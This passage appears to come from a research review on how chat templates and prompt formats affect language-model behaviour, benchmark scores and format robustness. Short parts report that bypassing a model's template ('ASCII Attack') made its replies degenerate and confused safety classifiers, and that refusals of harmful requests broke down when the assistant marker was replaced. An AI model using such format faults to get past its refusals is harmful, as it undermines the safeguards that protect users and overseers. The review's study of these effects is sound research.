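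These tokens were the same in every training example, while the user's message always changed. Loos and Eberle suggest that training can store a behaviour at the few positions that never vary. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to show odd habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one system prompt and tested them under others. They then replaced the trained model's states with the untrained model's. Habits that spread to other system prompts depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which every conversation contains, while habits that stayed with their own system prompt depended more on the positions before the user's message.

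In one of Loos and Eberle's tests, models trained to parse sentences wrote replies using stored states that the original model had computed for both the prompt and the growing reply. Between 17% and 41% of these replies ended in loops of repeated labels or closing brackets. Loops were rare in nearly all the other tests, so a mismatch between stored states and weights can cause them but usually does not.

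All of these models were already chat models before the experiment, so the study shows where further narrow training leaves its effects, not where the original post-training did. The results also depend on the training method. Loos and Eberle used LoRA with a low learning rate, and the LoRA version of Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when given the original model's stored prompt. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the model still answered in German about 60% of the time with that stored prompt. Developers often adjust all the weights in post-training, so ordinary chat models may rely less on these positions.

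### Judgments that the answer does not reflect

The exchanges of stored states mostly concern style and habits. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked at a judgment with a right answer. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two answer words and computed a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

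d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a stronger preference for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text does, and z converts this probability to the scale of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to get the stronger preference for "AI".

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), enough to lower the AUC of a model that had been guessing from 50% to about 40%. The decline appeared in 14 of 18 comparisons and was very small in two of the six families. Many models gave the same answer for almost every text, so d′ describes the graded preferences behind the answers.

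Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and text collection, d′ was 0.09 for the base models and −0.25 for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt. With their own chat templates, the post-trained models averaged even lower, at −0.35, so a missing template does not explain the result.

The models' internal states still contained the information. Laubrock's probes, simple classifiers that use only these states, separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. A classifier that only counted words did as well or better, so the clues were mostly ordinary.

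To locate the change, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and SFT versions of the same model, for both OLMo 2 and Apertus, a Swiss open model. Each prompt contained the text, the question, and "Antwort:" (German for "Answer:"), in that order. The table shows d′ on the textbook summaries after a swap at layer 16 of 32. For OLMo 2, the third column gives the range over all layers tested.

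| Model that receives the states | No exchange | States of the text | States after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base, from SFT | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus SFT, from base | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 base, from SFT | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 SFT, from base | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

Exchanging the states of the question and the answer cue transferred the whole difference between the two versions, while exchanging those of the text had almost no effect. On the chat messages, the answer cue accounted for more of this difference than the question did. Before the middle of the network, the text's own states also contributed in Apertus, and the instruction before the text contributed in both models. After receiving states from the SFT version, the Apertus base model did worse than the SFT version itself, so combining states from two versions has effects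 of its own.

For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but some base models did not use this information in their answers. After SFT, Apertus's score rose from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54, and OLMo 2's from 0.80 to 3.36. From about the middle of the network, the positions after the statement again accounted for the change. In earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed, and in OLMo 2 they accounted for up to 82% of the improvement.

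Laubrock argues that SFT teaches a model how to use what it already represents, and that the training data determine whether this helps. In OLMo 2's SFT data, he found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. To test his explanation, he fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The added judgments raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the summaries. They lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages, because the signs of AI writing in news differ from those in chats.

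### What a misplaced marker may disturb

Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, apart from the comparison above. The important positions were where the prompt used plain words to pose the task and ask for the answer. In a templated chat, the end-of-turn and assistant-start markers take that place. Minder and colleagues found much of the trained behaviour at those tokens, as did Loos and Eberle.

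A missing or misplaced marker therefore probably disturbs the positions from which the model produces its reply, but leaves its processing of the user's message largely intact. This would explain why Kimi K2 stopped calling tools when its prompt lacked the assistant-start marker, even though its weights had not changed. It would also fit Yun and colleagues' result that invented markers in the right places make little difference, since the model can still treat those positions as a boundary.

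This step is an inference, because none of these studies damaged a marker and then looked for the effects inside the network. Maczan came closest, but he restored only one behaviour, and he did so by changing the states of the generated tokens rather than those of the prompt tokens.

Activation patching could directly test whether the network's states at the template markers trigger the chat behaviour. A researcher would give a chat model the same questions twice, once with the correct template and once with a faulty one. The fault should keep the number of tokens the same, for example by replacing the assistant-start marker with unrelated tokens, so that positions match across the two runs. The researcher would then copy the states at the marker positions from the correct run into the faulty one, layer by layer, and count how many replies recover. As a control, they would copy the same number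 of states from the user's message instead.

If the inference is right, replacing the states at the marker positions should restore most replies, while replacing those at the message positions should restore few. If the faulty run recovers only when the message's states are replaced too, the marker must also have changed how the model processed the message. A fault at the start of the user's turn could cause this, because every later token can attend to it. The comparison has to cover whole replies and several layers, since copying the final position's state at the last layer would restore the first token of the reply almost automatically.

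## How is sensitivity to format tested, and how can the tests mislead?

A test of format sensitivity gives a model the same task in several formats and compares the scores. If the score drops in one format, the model may be worse at the task in that format, but chance, the software that runs the model and the program that scores its answers can also lower the score. Researchers can separate these causes most easily with an open model, because they control the exact tokens it receives.

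### A test battery for one open model

Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient example because Meta released both the base model and the chat version. A researcher could test the chat version in six conditions:

| Condition | What to measure | Comparison that isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct template | Accuracy, rate of degenerate text, share of replies that reach the length limit | A second run with another random seed, to show how much results vary by chance |
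| One marker removed | The same, plus the share of replies that continue the user's message | Each marker removed in turn, to show which one matters |
| No template | Accuracy, rate of degenerate text | Plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, to show whether the model needs the special tokens or only the turns |
| Another family's template, such as ChatML | Accuracy, rate of degenerate text | Invented markers in the same places, to show whether the other family's markers do any special harm |
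| 30 delimiters between worked examples | Average accuracy, worst accuracy, spread | The same replies scored in a second way, to separate wrong answers from unrecognised ones |
| Plain documents | Perplexity | The base model on the same documents, both raw and as an assistant's reply, to separate lost ability from the missing template |

Suppose the model scores 75% with its template, 50% with no template and 73% with plain labels. Most of the loss then comes from the missing turn boundary rather than the missing special tokens. If the base model loops as often as the chat version on the same raw text, post-training did not cause the loops.

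All conditions should use the same questions and allow the same reply length. A 50-token limit would hide nearly all the late-starting loops that Kwon and Zou counted as degenerate text.

Equal scores don't show that two formats have the same effect, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.66% of the problems one copy was right and the other wrong. The number of questions needed to show that two conditions are equal within a margin m is

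n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) / m )² × d

Here d is the share of questions answered correctly in only one of the two conditions. The constants give an 80% chance of showing equality when there is no true difference, with a 5% risk of a false result. With d at 14%, which is typical for compressed models on MMLU, a margin of two points requires about 2,164 questions. The formula applies equally to one model tested in two formats.

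Chance also inflates the spread, because the best of 30 scores is partly due to good luck and the worst partly due to bad luck. If all 30 delimiters were equally good, and exactly one of any two gave the right answer on 14% of 1,000 questions, the expected spread would be about 3.4 points. A program like FormatSpread could guard against this with little computation by picking the best and worst delimiters on half of the questions and measuring the gap between them on the other half.

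### What 300 clean samples show

Suppose the researcher collects 300 long replies and finds no gibberish. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 test samples contain no gibberish, the 95% upper confidence bound on the gibberish rate is about 1%. A service that handles a million requests could therefore still produce up to 10,000 gibberish replies. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 samples with no gibberish.

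The bound applies only to the kind of input the researcher sampled. If all 300 replies were to ordinary questions in the correct template, the bound does not cover prompts with a missing marker. Repeating one prompt 300 times gives a bound for that prompt alone.

### Directed search for rare failures

When failures are too rare for plain sampling, a program can search for them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built such a program, RareTrap, which also estimates how common the failures are. The study appeared in September 2026 and looked for two failures: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and extreme repetition. It scored repetition as

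r = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

Dₙ is the share of a reply's n-token sequences that are distinct. The score is near 0 when a reply hardly repeats itself and near 1 when it keeps repeating one phrase. Eshra and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99.

To make a prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. The result is usually a meaningless string of characters from several scripts, which RareTrap sends to the model under test. The search then has three steps:

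1. RareTrap tries 200 prompts. If at least 20 cause the failure, it reports their share and stops.
2. Otherwise it extends the set to 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe replies. It makes small random changes to their underlying numbers, and accepts a new prompt only if its reply is at least as severe as the weakest of those 100.
3. It repeats this with each new set of 1,000 until at least a tenth of the set reaches the failure threshold.

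Each round of selection keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, so it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. In one search for repetition in Qwen3-14B, RareTrap took three rounds, and 41% of the prompts in the last set crossed the threshold. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.41 = 0.00041, or about one prompt in 2,400. The search used 3,700 prompts, and that many independent random prompts would have produced only one or two such failures.

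The table gives the estimated share of prompts that caused each failure, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues measured only length for the two commercial models.

| Model | At least 20,000 tokens | Extreme repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 7.4% |
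| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% | not tested |

The failures took several forms. GPT-OSS wrote "Wait, I'm stuck", then repeated the same passage up to the length limit. Qwen3.5 drafted a sensible request for clarification, labelled it final, and kept redrafting it. In another reply, it repeated one sentence pattern, filling the same slot with more than 370 different words. Mistral invented both sides of a conversation about American history, and OLMo ended with a long run of lion emoji. Nemotron-3.5 once repeated itself for thousands of tokens in its reasoning, then gave a concise, sensible answer. A test that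 checks only final answers would miss failures like this.

These percentages describe strange prompts, so they don't predict how often users will see such failures. The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Replacing Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered the repetition estimate for Qwen3.8-27B from 5.0% to 0.09%. The open models always picked the most probable token, which probably encourages loops. Eshra and colleagues checked four settings against plain sampling and found good agreement, but they didn't check the rarest estimates.

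The study also kept the chat interface fixed and included no base models. Repeating the search with a marker removed, or with no template, would show whether a damaged format makes these failures more common.

### Software that changes the prompt

The program that runs a model can change the prompt after the researcher has prepared it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on several serving programs and applied each model's chat template themselves to keep the prompts identical. Ollama still added a start token, even in the mode meant for raw text, and LMDeploy did the same for one model.

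Removing the extra start token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 8.34 points in Ollama. The gain for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters was 7.35 points in Ollama and 4.70 in LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B has no start token in its template, and its score didn't change.

By default, Ollama also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Turning this penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. The penalty probably also suppresses loops, so a researcher who leaves it on could underestimate the rate of degenerate text.

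A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software used to run it. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) matched OpenAI's published scores for GPT-OSS-20B only after switching to the model's own Harmony format and the tools the model had in training. It made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the format.

The best safeguard is to compare the final prompt with the intended one, token by token. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing line break or trailing space can cause "significant degradation" when the model goes into use. Laguna's developers therefore run a similar check in reinforcement learning, confirming after each step that the text from the template exactly matches the text from training.

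### The template switch in lm-evaluation-harness

Many researchers run benchmarks with lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from EleutherAI. Turning on its chat template option also changes other parts of the prompt. According to its documentation, the harness normally puts a space between the question and the answer, but leaves it out when the template is on. With the template on, it also turns the worked examples into earlier user and assistant turns.

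A comparison of "template on" with "template off" mixes three changes. Westerhoff and colleagues found in the larger of their tests that the placement of examples can matter a lot. Researchers can separate the effect of the template from that of the turns by adding an intermediate condition in which the harness keeps the examples in one message. The examples must also stay in the same order. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

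The missing space matters when the harness compares the probabilities of answer options, because it can change which token stands for each letter. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the templates of Mistral and Falcon chat models omit the final space, so the most probable next token was often the space itself rather than a permitted answer. The scoring method still returned a result because it compared only the permitted answers, however improbable they all were.

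Verma also shows how large such an error can be by scoring Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth applied the chat template and took the most probable answer letter at the start of the reply, where the model did not reliably put its answer. It gave 21.1%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The gap between this method and scoring the model's written answer was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction works for all models.

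Guo and colleagues propose a simple check, which is to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens:

μ = p(first token of option 1) + p(first token of option 2) + …

If μ is below 0.5, the model is more likely to start its reply with something other than one of the options. Opening the reply with a few fixed words often raises μ. In the prompt that Guo and colleagues studied, this raised the median μ from below 0.5 to above 0.5 in all nine models. The tester must also check that the options start with different tokens, since first-token probabilities cannot otherwise distinguish them.

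### Gibberish that gets a score

Many tests score every reply, including replies that contain no answer. In *ASCII Attack* (2026), bypassing Gemma 4 31B's template raised the share of degenerate replies from 0.3% to 76.9% on one set of 320 prompts, and safety classifiers scored these replies as unsafe. A different classifier might score them as harmless. Either way, the score would reflect the model's incoherence rather than its tendency to comply with harmful requests.

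Accuracy also depends on how researchers treat unreadable replies. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts them as wrong, while *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them from the calculation. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 wrongly, and gives unreadable, looping replies to the other 200. Its accuracy is 60% by the first rule and 75% by the second. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) describes some scoring programs that assign an option when they can't find one in the reply. If the program guessed at random among four options, the expected accuracy would be 65%.

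Even complete answers can get very different scores depending on the rule used to find the final number. Verma scored one saved set of GSM8K replies with three such rules, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Singh changed a similar rule for one model, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

A language model used as a judge may fail to detect formatting errors. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of a model's answers. The judge's pass rate changed by at most 0.24 percentage points, although the share of answers that a parser could read fell to as little as 39.9%.

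A good report gives the rate of unreadable replies next to the accuracy. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) does this for its reasoning tests. The rate was 0% before and after training, so changes in answer format can't explain its gains. For a format test, researchers should also count replies that loop or are cut off by the length limit in every condition before scoring.

### Giving both models the same reply opening

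Comparing a base model with its post-trained version also requires a way to handle their different prompt formats. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and instruction-tuned models a direct question in their template. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead removes the template from chat models so that all models receive the same raw text. Neither method isolates the effect of post-training.

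In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used a third approach to test whether post-training was the reason Google's Gemma chat models often write distressed replies, with phrases like "I give up", after users repeatedly reject their answers. They cut off 20 strongly distressed replies from the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, either 20 tokens in or where emotional language first appeared. Claude Sonnet then paraphrased these openings so they would not favour Gemma's own style.

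Base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each continued every opening 50 times, and another model rated the distress in each continuation from 0 to 10. The three base models behaved similarly to one another. When continuing neutral openings to number puzzles, Gemma's chat version scored 5 or more in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. The increase in Gemma therefore seems to come from its own post-training rather than from chat training in general.

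A shared opening gives the base model a clear text to continue, so it doesn't have to recognise an instruction first. But it skips the start of the reply, where Minder and colleagues found the largest differences between base and chat models. All the openings also came from one chat model's distressed replies, and paraphrasing may not remove every trace of that origin. The method is best for testing how a reply develops, and cannot show whether a model would have started that way by itself.

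### What outsiders cannot test

Most commercial services accept a list of messages and apply the chat template themselves. Customers can change the delimiters or wording inside a message, but they usually can't remove a turn marker, use another template or send raw text. They can therefore usually run only the first and fifth of the six conditions in the battery, and even then they can't confirm that the service applied the template correctly.

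Customers also cannot compute perplexity unless the service reports the probability of each token in a text they supply. Guo and colleagues' check needs the same probabilities. According to the harness documentation, tasks scored by probability work only with services that complete a given text, not with chat services.

The tests that remain possible show only part of a model's behavior. In Eshra and colleagues' search, nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the length limit used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no text. The researchers could count those tokens but could not check whether the reasoning looped. Safety filters blocked 73% of their initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the result for that model reflects both the model and the filter.

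For these reasons, evidence about missing templates comes mostly from open models, which are often smaller than the leading commercial ones. Pape and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a commercial service record the provider, exact model name, date and all settings, and repeat important tests, because the provider can change hidden parts of the system at any time.

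## What makes a model less dependent on one format?

Developers can train a model to handle more formats, or make sure it always receives the format it was trained on. Some remedies prevent wrong turn markers, some make answers steadier when the layout or wording of a message changes, and some improve a chat model's predictions of ordinary text. Researchers have not shown that any one remedy fixes all three problems.

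| Remedy | Wrong or missing markers | Layout and wording | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many phrasings | No evidence | Higher average and worst scores | No evidence |
| Assistant character in pretraining | Values survived one changed marker, refusals did not | No evidence | General test scores mostly unchanged |
| Training on random sampling | No evidence | Much better sampling with four wordings | Slightly lower perplexity for most models |
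| Mixing in pretraining text | No evidence | No evidence | Smaller losses on benchmarks |
| Naming the delimiter in the prompt | No effect expected | Higher average, but not always a smaller spread | No effect expected |
| Shipping and checking the template | Prevents many errors | No effect expected | No effect expected |

### Training on many phrasings

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to show it each task in several phrasings during SFT. Sadrieh (2026) measured how much this helps in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. In the thesis, "template" means a phrasing of a task inside the user's message, not a chat template.

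Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets that included question answering, summarization and sentiment classification. Each dataset came with several human-written phrasings. The 11 test datasets contained kinds of task absent from training, such as choosing the more plausible cause of an event. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 100 here and measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply in the same order.

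The table shows the two smallest models' scores on the test datasets after training on different numbers of phrasings. The worst score uses the lowest-scoring phrasing for each dataset.

| Phrasings per training dataset | Llama3.2-1B, average | Llama3.2-1B, worst | Qwen3-0.6B, average | Qwen3-0.6B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 27.4 | 52.1 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 37.9 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 26.9 | 53.8 | 39.2 |
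| 5.3 on average | 52.2 | 30.9 | 54.8 | 44.1 |
| 6.3 on average | 54.1 | 37.5 | 54.9 | 45.2 |

Between the first row and the last, the worst score rose by about 10 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen. But Llama did worse with three phrasings than with two. Sadrieh attributes this to the third phrasing. Training on it alone gave a lower score than training on the second alone. The thesis's significance tests resample the test questions but not the training runs, so the drop could also be a chance difference between runs.

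Picking one good phrasing per dataset did not work as a substitute for training on many. Sadrieh used the results of a model trained on many phrasings to find the best and worst phrasing of each training dataset, then trained new models on only the best or only the worst. Llama averaged 44.9 with the phrasings ranked best and 49.4 with randomly chosen ones. Qwen scored 53.2 with the best phrasings and 54.1 with the worst. The best phrasing was the same for both models in only about 30% of the datasets.

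One reason is that a phrasing that works for one question often fails on another. Sadrieh measured this with

ρ = 1 − G / L

G is the gap between the best and worst phrasings' average scores on a whole dataset. L is the gap between the best and worst phrasings on a single question, averaged over all questions. Suppose a model answers two questions, and gets only the first right with one phrasing and only the second right with another. Both phrasings average 50%, so G is 0, but the gap on each question is 1, so L is 1 and ρ is 1. If the model got both questions right with one phrasing and neither with the other, G and L would both be 1 and ρ would be 0.

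The average ρ was 54%, so comparing average scores misses more than half of the sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues had similarly found steady averages but different answers to individual questions. But a high ρ does not always mean that phrasings suit particular questions, because a model that guessed at random would also have a small G and a large L.

### Resolving conflicts between phrasings

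Sadrieh also looked at why training on many phrasings leaves so much variation. Each training step computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. In Llama3.2-1B, different phrasings of the same examples pushed 57% of the weights in opposite directions. Averaging their gradients shrank the update by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, computes a separate gradient for each phrasing and drops the smallest 20% of its entries. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining values and averages only those with the same sign as the total. For example, if the values from three phrasings are +3, +1 and −2, the total is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the −2 and averages the other two to get +2. A plain average would give about +0.67.

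Sadrieh measured how much a model's score on a question varied across phrasings, counting only questions that the model could answer with at least one phrasing. Compared with ordinary training on many phrasings, Prompt-TIES lowered this variance from 0.114 to 0.067 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.124 to 0.056 for Qwen3-0.6B. Llama's average score fell by about two points and Qwen's by less than one, and the worst scores hardly changed. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

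A model can answer more consistently and still be wrong. Sadrieh chose six questions on which the ordinary model's answers varied most and asked each one in seven phrasings. The ordinary model got 20 of the 42 answers right, and the Prompt-TIES model got 29. But on one question, about what happened after a couple got engaged, the ordinary model was right three times and the Prompt-TIES model never was.

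The main drawback of training on many phrasings is the extra computation, because each phrasing adds another set of training examples. There is little sign that it harms performance with a favourable phrasing. On the training tasks, Llama3.2-1B's score with the best phrasing rose from 65.3 to 72.4 when it trained on 5.3 phrasings instead of one. On new tasks, its score fell from 63.5 to 62.3, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63.4 to 63.7.

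Sadrieh varied only the text inside the message, so the results do not show whether a model can learn to handle incorrect turn markers. Yun and colleagues trained a small model on several chat templates, but they measured the variety and correctness of its replies, not how well it handled damaged markers. To test this, researchers could include prompts with missing or misplaced markers in the training data, then compare the model's answers to prompts with and without those faults.

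### Putting the assistant into pretraining

Instead of leaving the assistant's character to post-training, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introduced it from the start of pretraining.

The researchers used a language model to write short first-person comments on 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the pretraining collection. The comments followed a "constitution" of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. The researchers inserted each comment at a random point in its document, after a special token that stands for the assistant. They also kept the model from using the comment when it predicted the rest of the document, so it still learned to predict that text as if the comment were not there. They then post-trained the model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the same character.

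Minder and colleagues tested how much the character depended on the chat format by replacing the special assistant token with the ordinary word "assistant" during evaluation. A figure caption describes this as removing the chat template, but according to the main text they changed only this one marker, which is a much milder disruption.

The models' choices in moral dilemmas and in questions about the constitution barely changed, and the models with comments throughout pretraining kept their lead over those without. However, refusals of harmful requests broke down in every model, and the models trained on the comments lost the most. The researchers conclude that values are harder to remove than refusals.

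Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The tests of values compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, while the tests of refusals judged written replies. Sadrieh found that, for Qwen3-0.6B trained on one phrasing, the gap between the best and worst phrasings was 25.5 points on written replies but only 10.3 when the program ranked the possible answers.

Two other experiments suggest that the assistant's character depends more on the content of post-training than on its markers. In the first, Minder and colleagues changed either the replies or the assistant marker in the post-training data. Early training on the comments led to safer choices in moral dilemmas only if the post-training replies were in the same character. Using the same marker as in pretraining made little difference.

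In the second, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. A conventionally pretrained model never cited the missing article, but a model with comments throughout pretraining cited it 21% as often as a model that had seen all the examples.

The benefit grew with scale. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage over conventional pretraining was about 2 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 18 points for one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Both models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be in a leading commercial model.

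Writing the comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the larger model. The comments made up only 0.55% of the training text, so they added little to the compute needed for pretraining, and a developer could reuse them for other models. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but the larger models that received comments at the end of pretraining did slightly worse on capability tests. The method also cannot repair a finished model.

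Later training can still damage a model's ability to answer in a given format. After Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on chemistry lessons, the models could no longer answer with a single letter. To score the replies, the researchers had to begin each one with "The best course of action is option".

### Retraining a lost skill

Baldelli and colleagues trained twelve chat models to produce random numbers, using prompts that each named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one number. This experiment, described earlier for its effect on perplexity, also shows whether narrow retraining still works when the wording changes.

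They compared two ways of training. The first draws many answers from the distribution and trains on them as in ordinary SFT. The second gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token:

q(v | p) = (total probability of answers that begin with p, then v) / (total probability of answers that begin with p)

Here p is the part of the answer written so far and v is the next token. Suppose each digit is a token and the possible answers are 12, 15 and 30, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The model's first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. This directly targets probability concentration.

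Every training prompt used the same wording, so Baldelli and colleagues tested four wordings: the original, one with the parameters in JSON, one that began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and one phrased as a question. The 18 test prompts used types of distribution absent from training. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. Each cell gives the lowest and highest values across the four wordings, and the last column is for training on sampled answers.

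| Model | As released | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.38–10.14 | 0.53–1.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.96–4.50 | 0.34–0.36 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.43–7.65 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.88–2.46 | 1.26–1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.51–1.84 | 0.46–0.48 |

With both training methods, all twelve models did better on their worst wording after training than on their best wording before it. After training, the wording also barely affected the larger models' performance, but Qwen3-1.7B's error was about twice as high with JSON as with the question. Before training, its worst wording had been only about 20% worse than its best.

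Some of the skill carried over to requests without a stated distribution, such as naming a random city. Training on sampled answers raised Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers from 10.9% to 35.9%, and training on probabilities raised it to 49.1%. The share fell in the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model.

The released version of Gemma-3-12B needed 1.367 bits to predict each byte of ordinary text. This fell to 1.217 after 189 steps of training on probabilities, then rose to 1.317 after 2,016 steps. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that shorter training is better.

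The training can make a model much worse in the format it normally uses. On 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62% to 2% or 3%, depending on the method. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 69% to 48% after 189 steps of training on probabilities, but recovered to 69% after 2,016 steps. Qwen3-14B did not get worse. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with reasoning turned off, may teach a model to give short answers even when it needs to work through a problem.

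### Shipping, checking and publishing the template

Operators can avoid many format errors without changing the model. Hugging Face has encouraged developers to publish the chat template alongside the model so software can apply it automatically. In one comparison cited by Asimov Addendum, Llama-2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.29% without. The difference varies greatly between models and tasks, as the earlier comparisons showed, but including the template takes almost no effort.

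A published template does not prevent every fault, as the Kimi K2 case showed, so hosts should also make the token-by-token comparison described earlier and repeat it whenever the software changes. The test conversations should include awkward cases, such as an assistant message that contains only a tool call, because a simple question and answer would not have exposed every fault in the Kimi K2 prompts.

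Customers of a closed service can't make this comparison, and they can also lose money if the company doesn't publish its template. Companies charge as little as a tenth of the normal price for input tokens they have already processed, but only if everything before those tokens is unchanged. Harmony puts its reasoning setting near the start of the prompt, so if a developer changes it after 120,000 tokens of conversation, the service has to process nearly all of them again, at up to ten times the discounted price. Asimov Addendum found that the same happens with OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini.

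Asimov Addendum proposes that companies publish their complete templates, including how they handle tool calls, images and reasoning, then agree on a shared format and keep it up to date. It cites the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, as a sign that competitors can adopt a common standard. ChatML shows why a shared format needs upkeep, because developers added their own extensions to make up for its text-only design and incomplete support for tools and reasoning. Formats diverged further in 2026 with Kimi K3's template program.

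A shared standard for prompt formats would make it easier to switch models and harder to apply the wrong markers. But existing models would need further fine-tuning to use it, and they might lose other skills in the process. A model trained on the standard could still fail if a host left out a marker.
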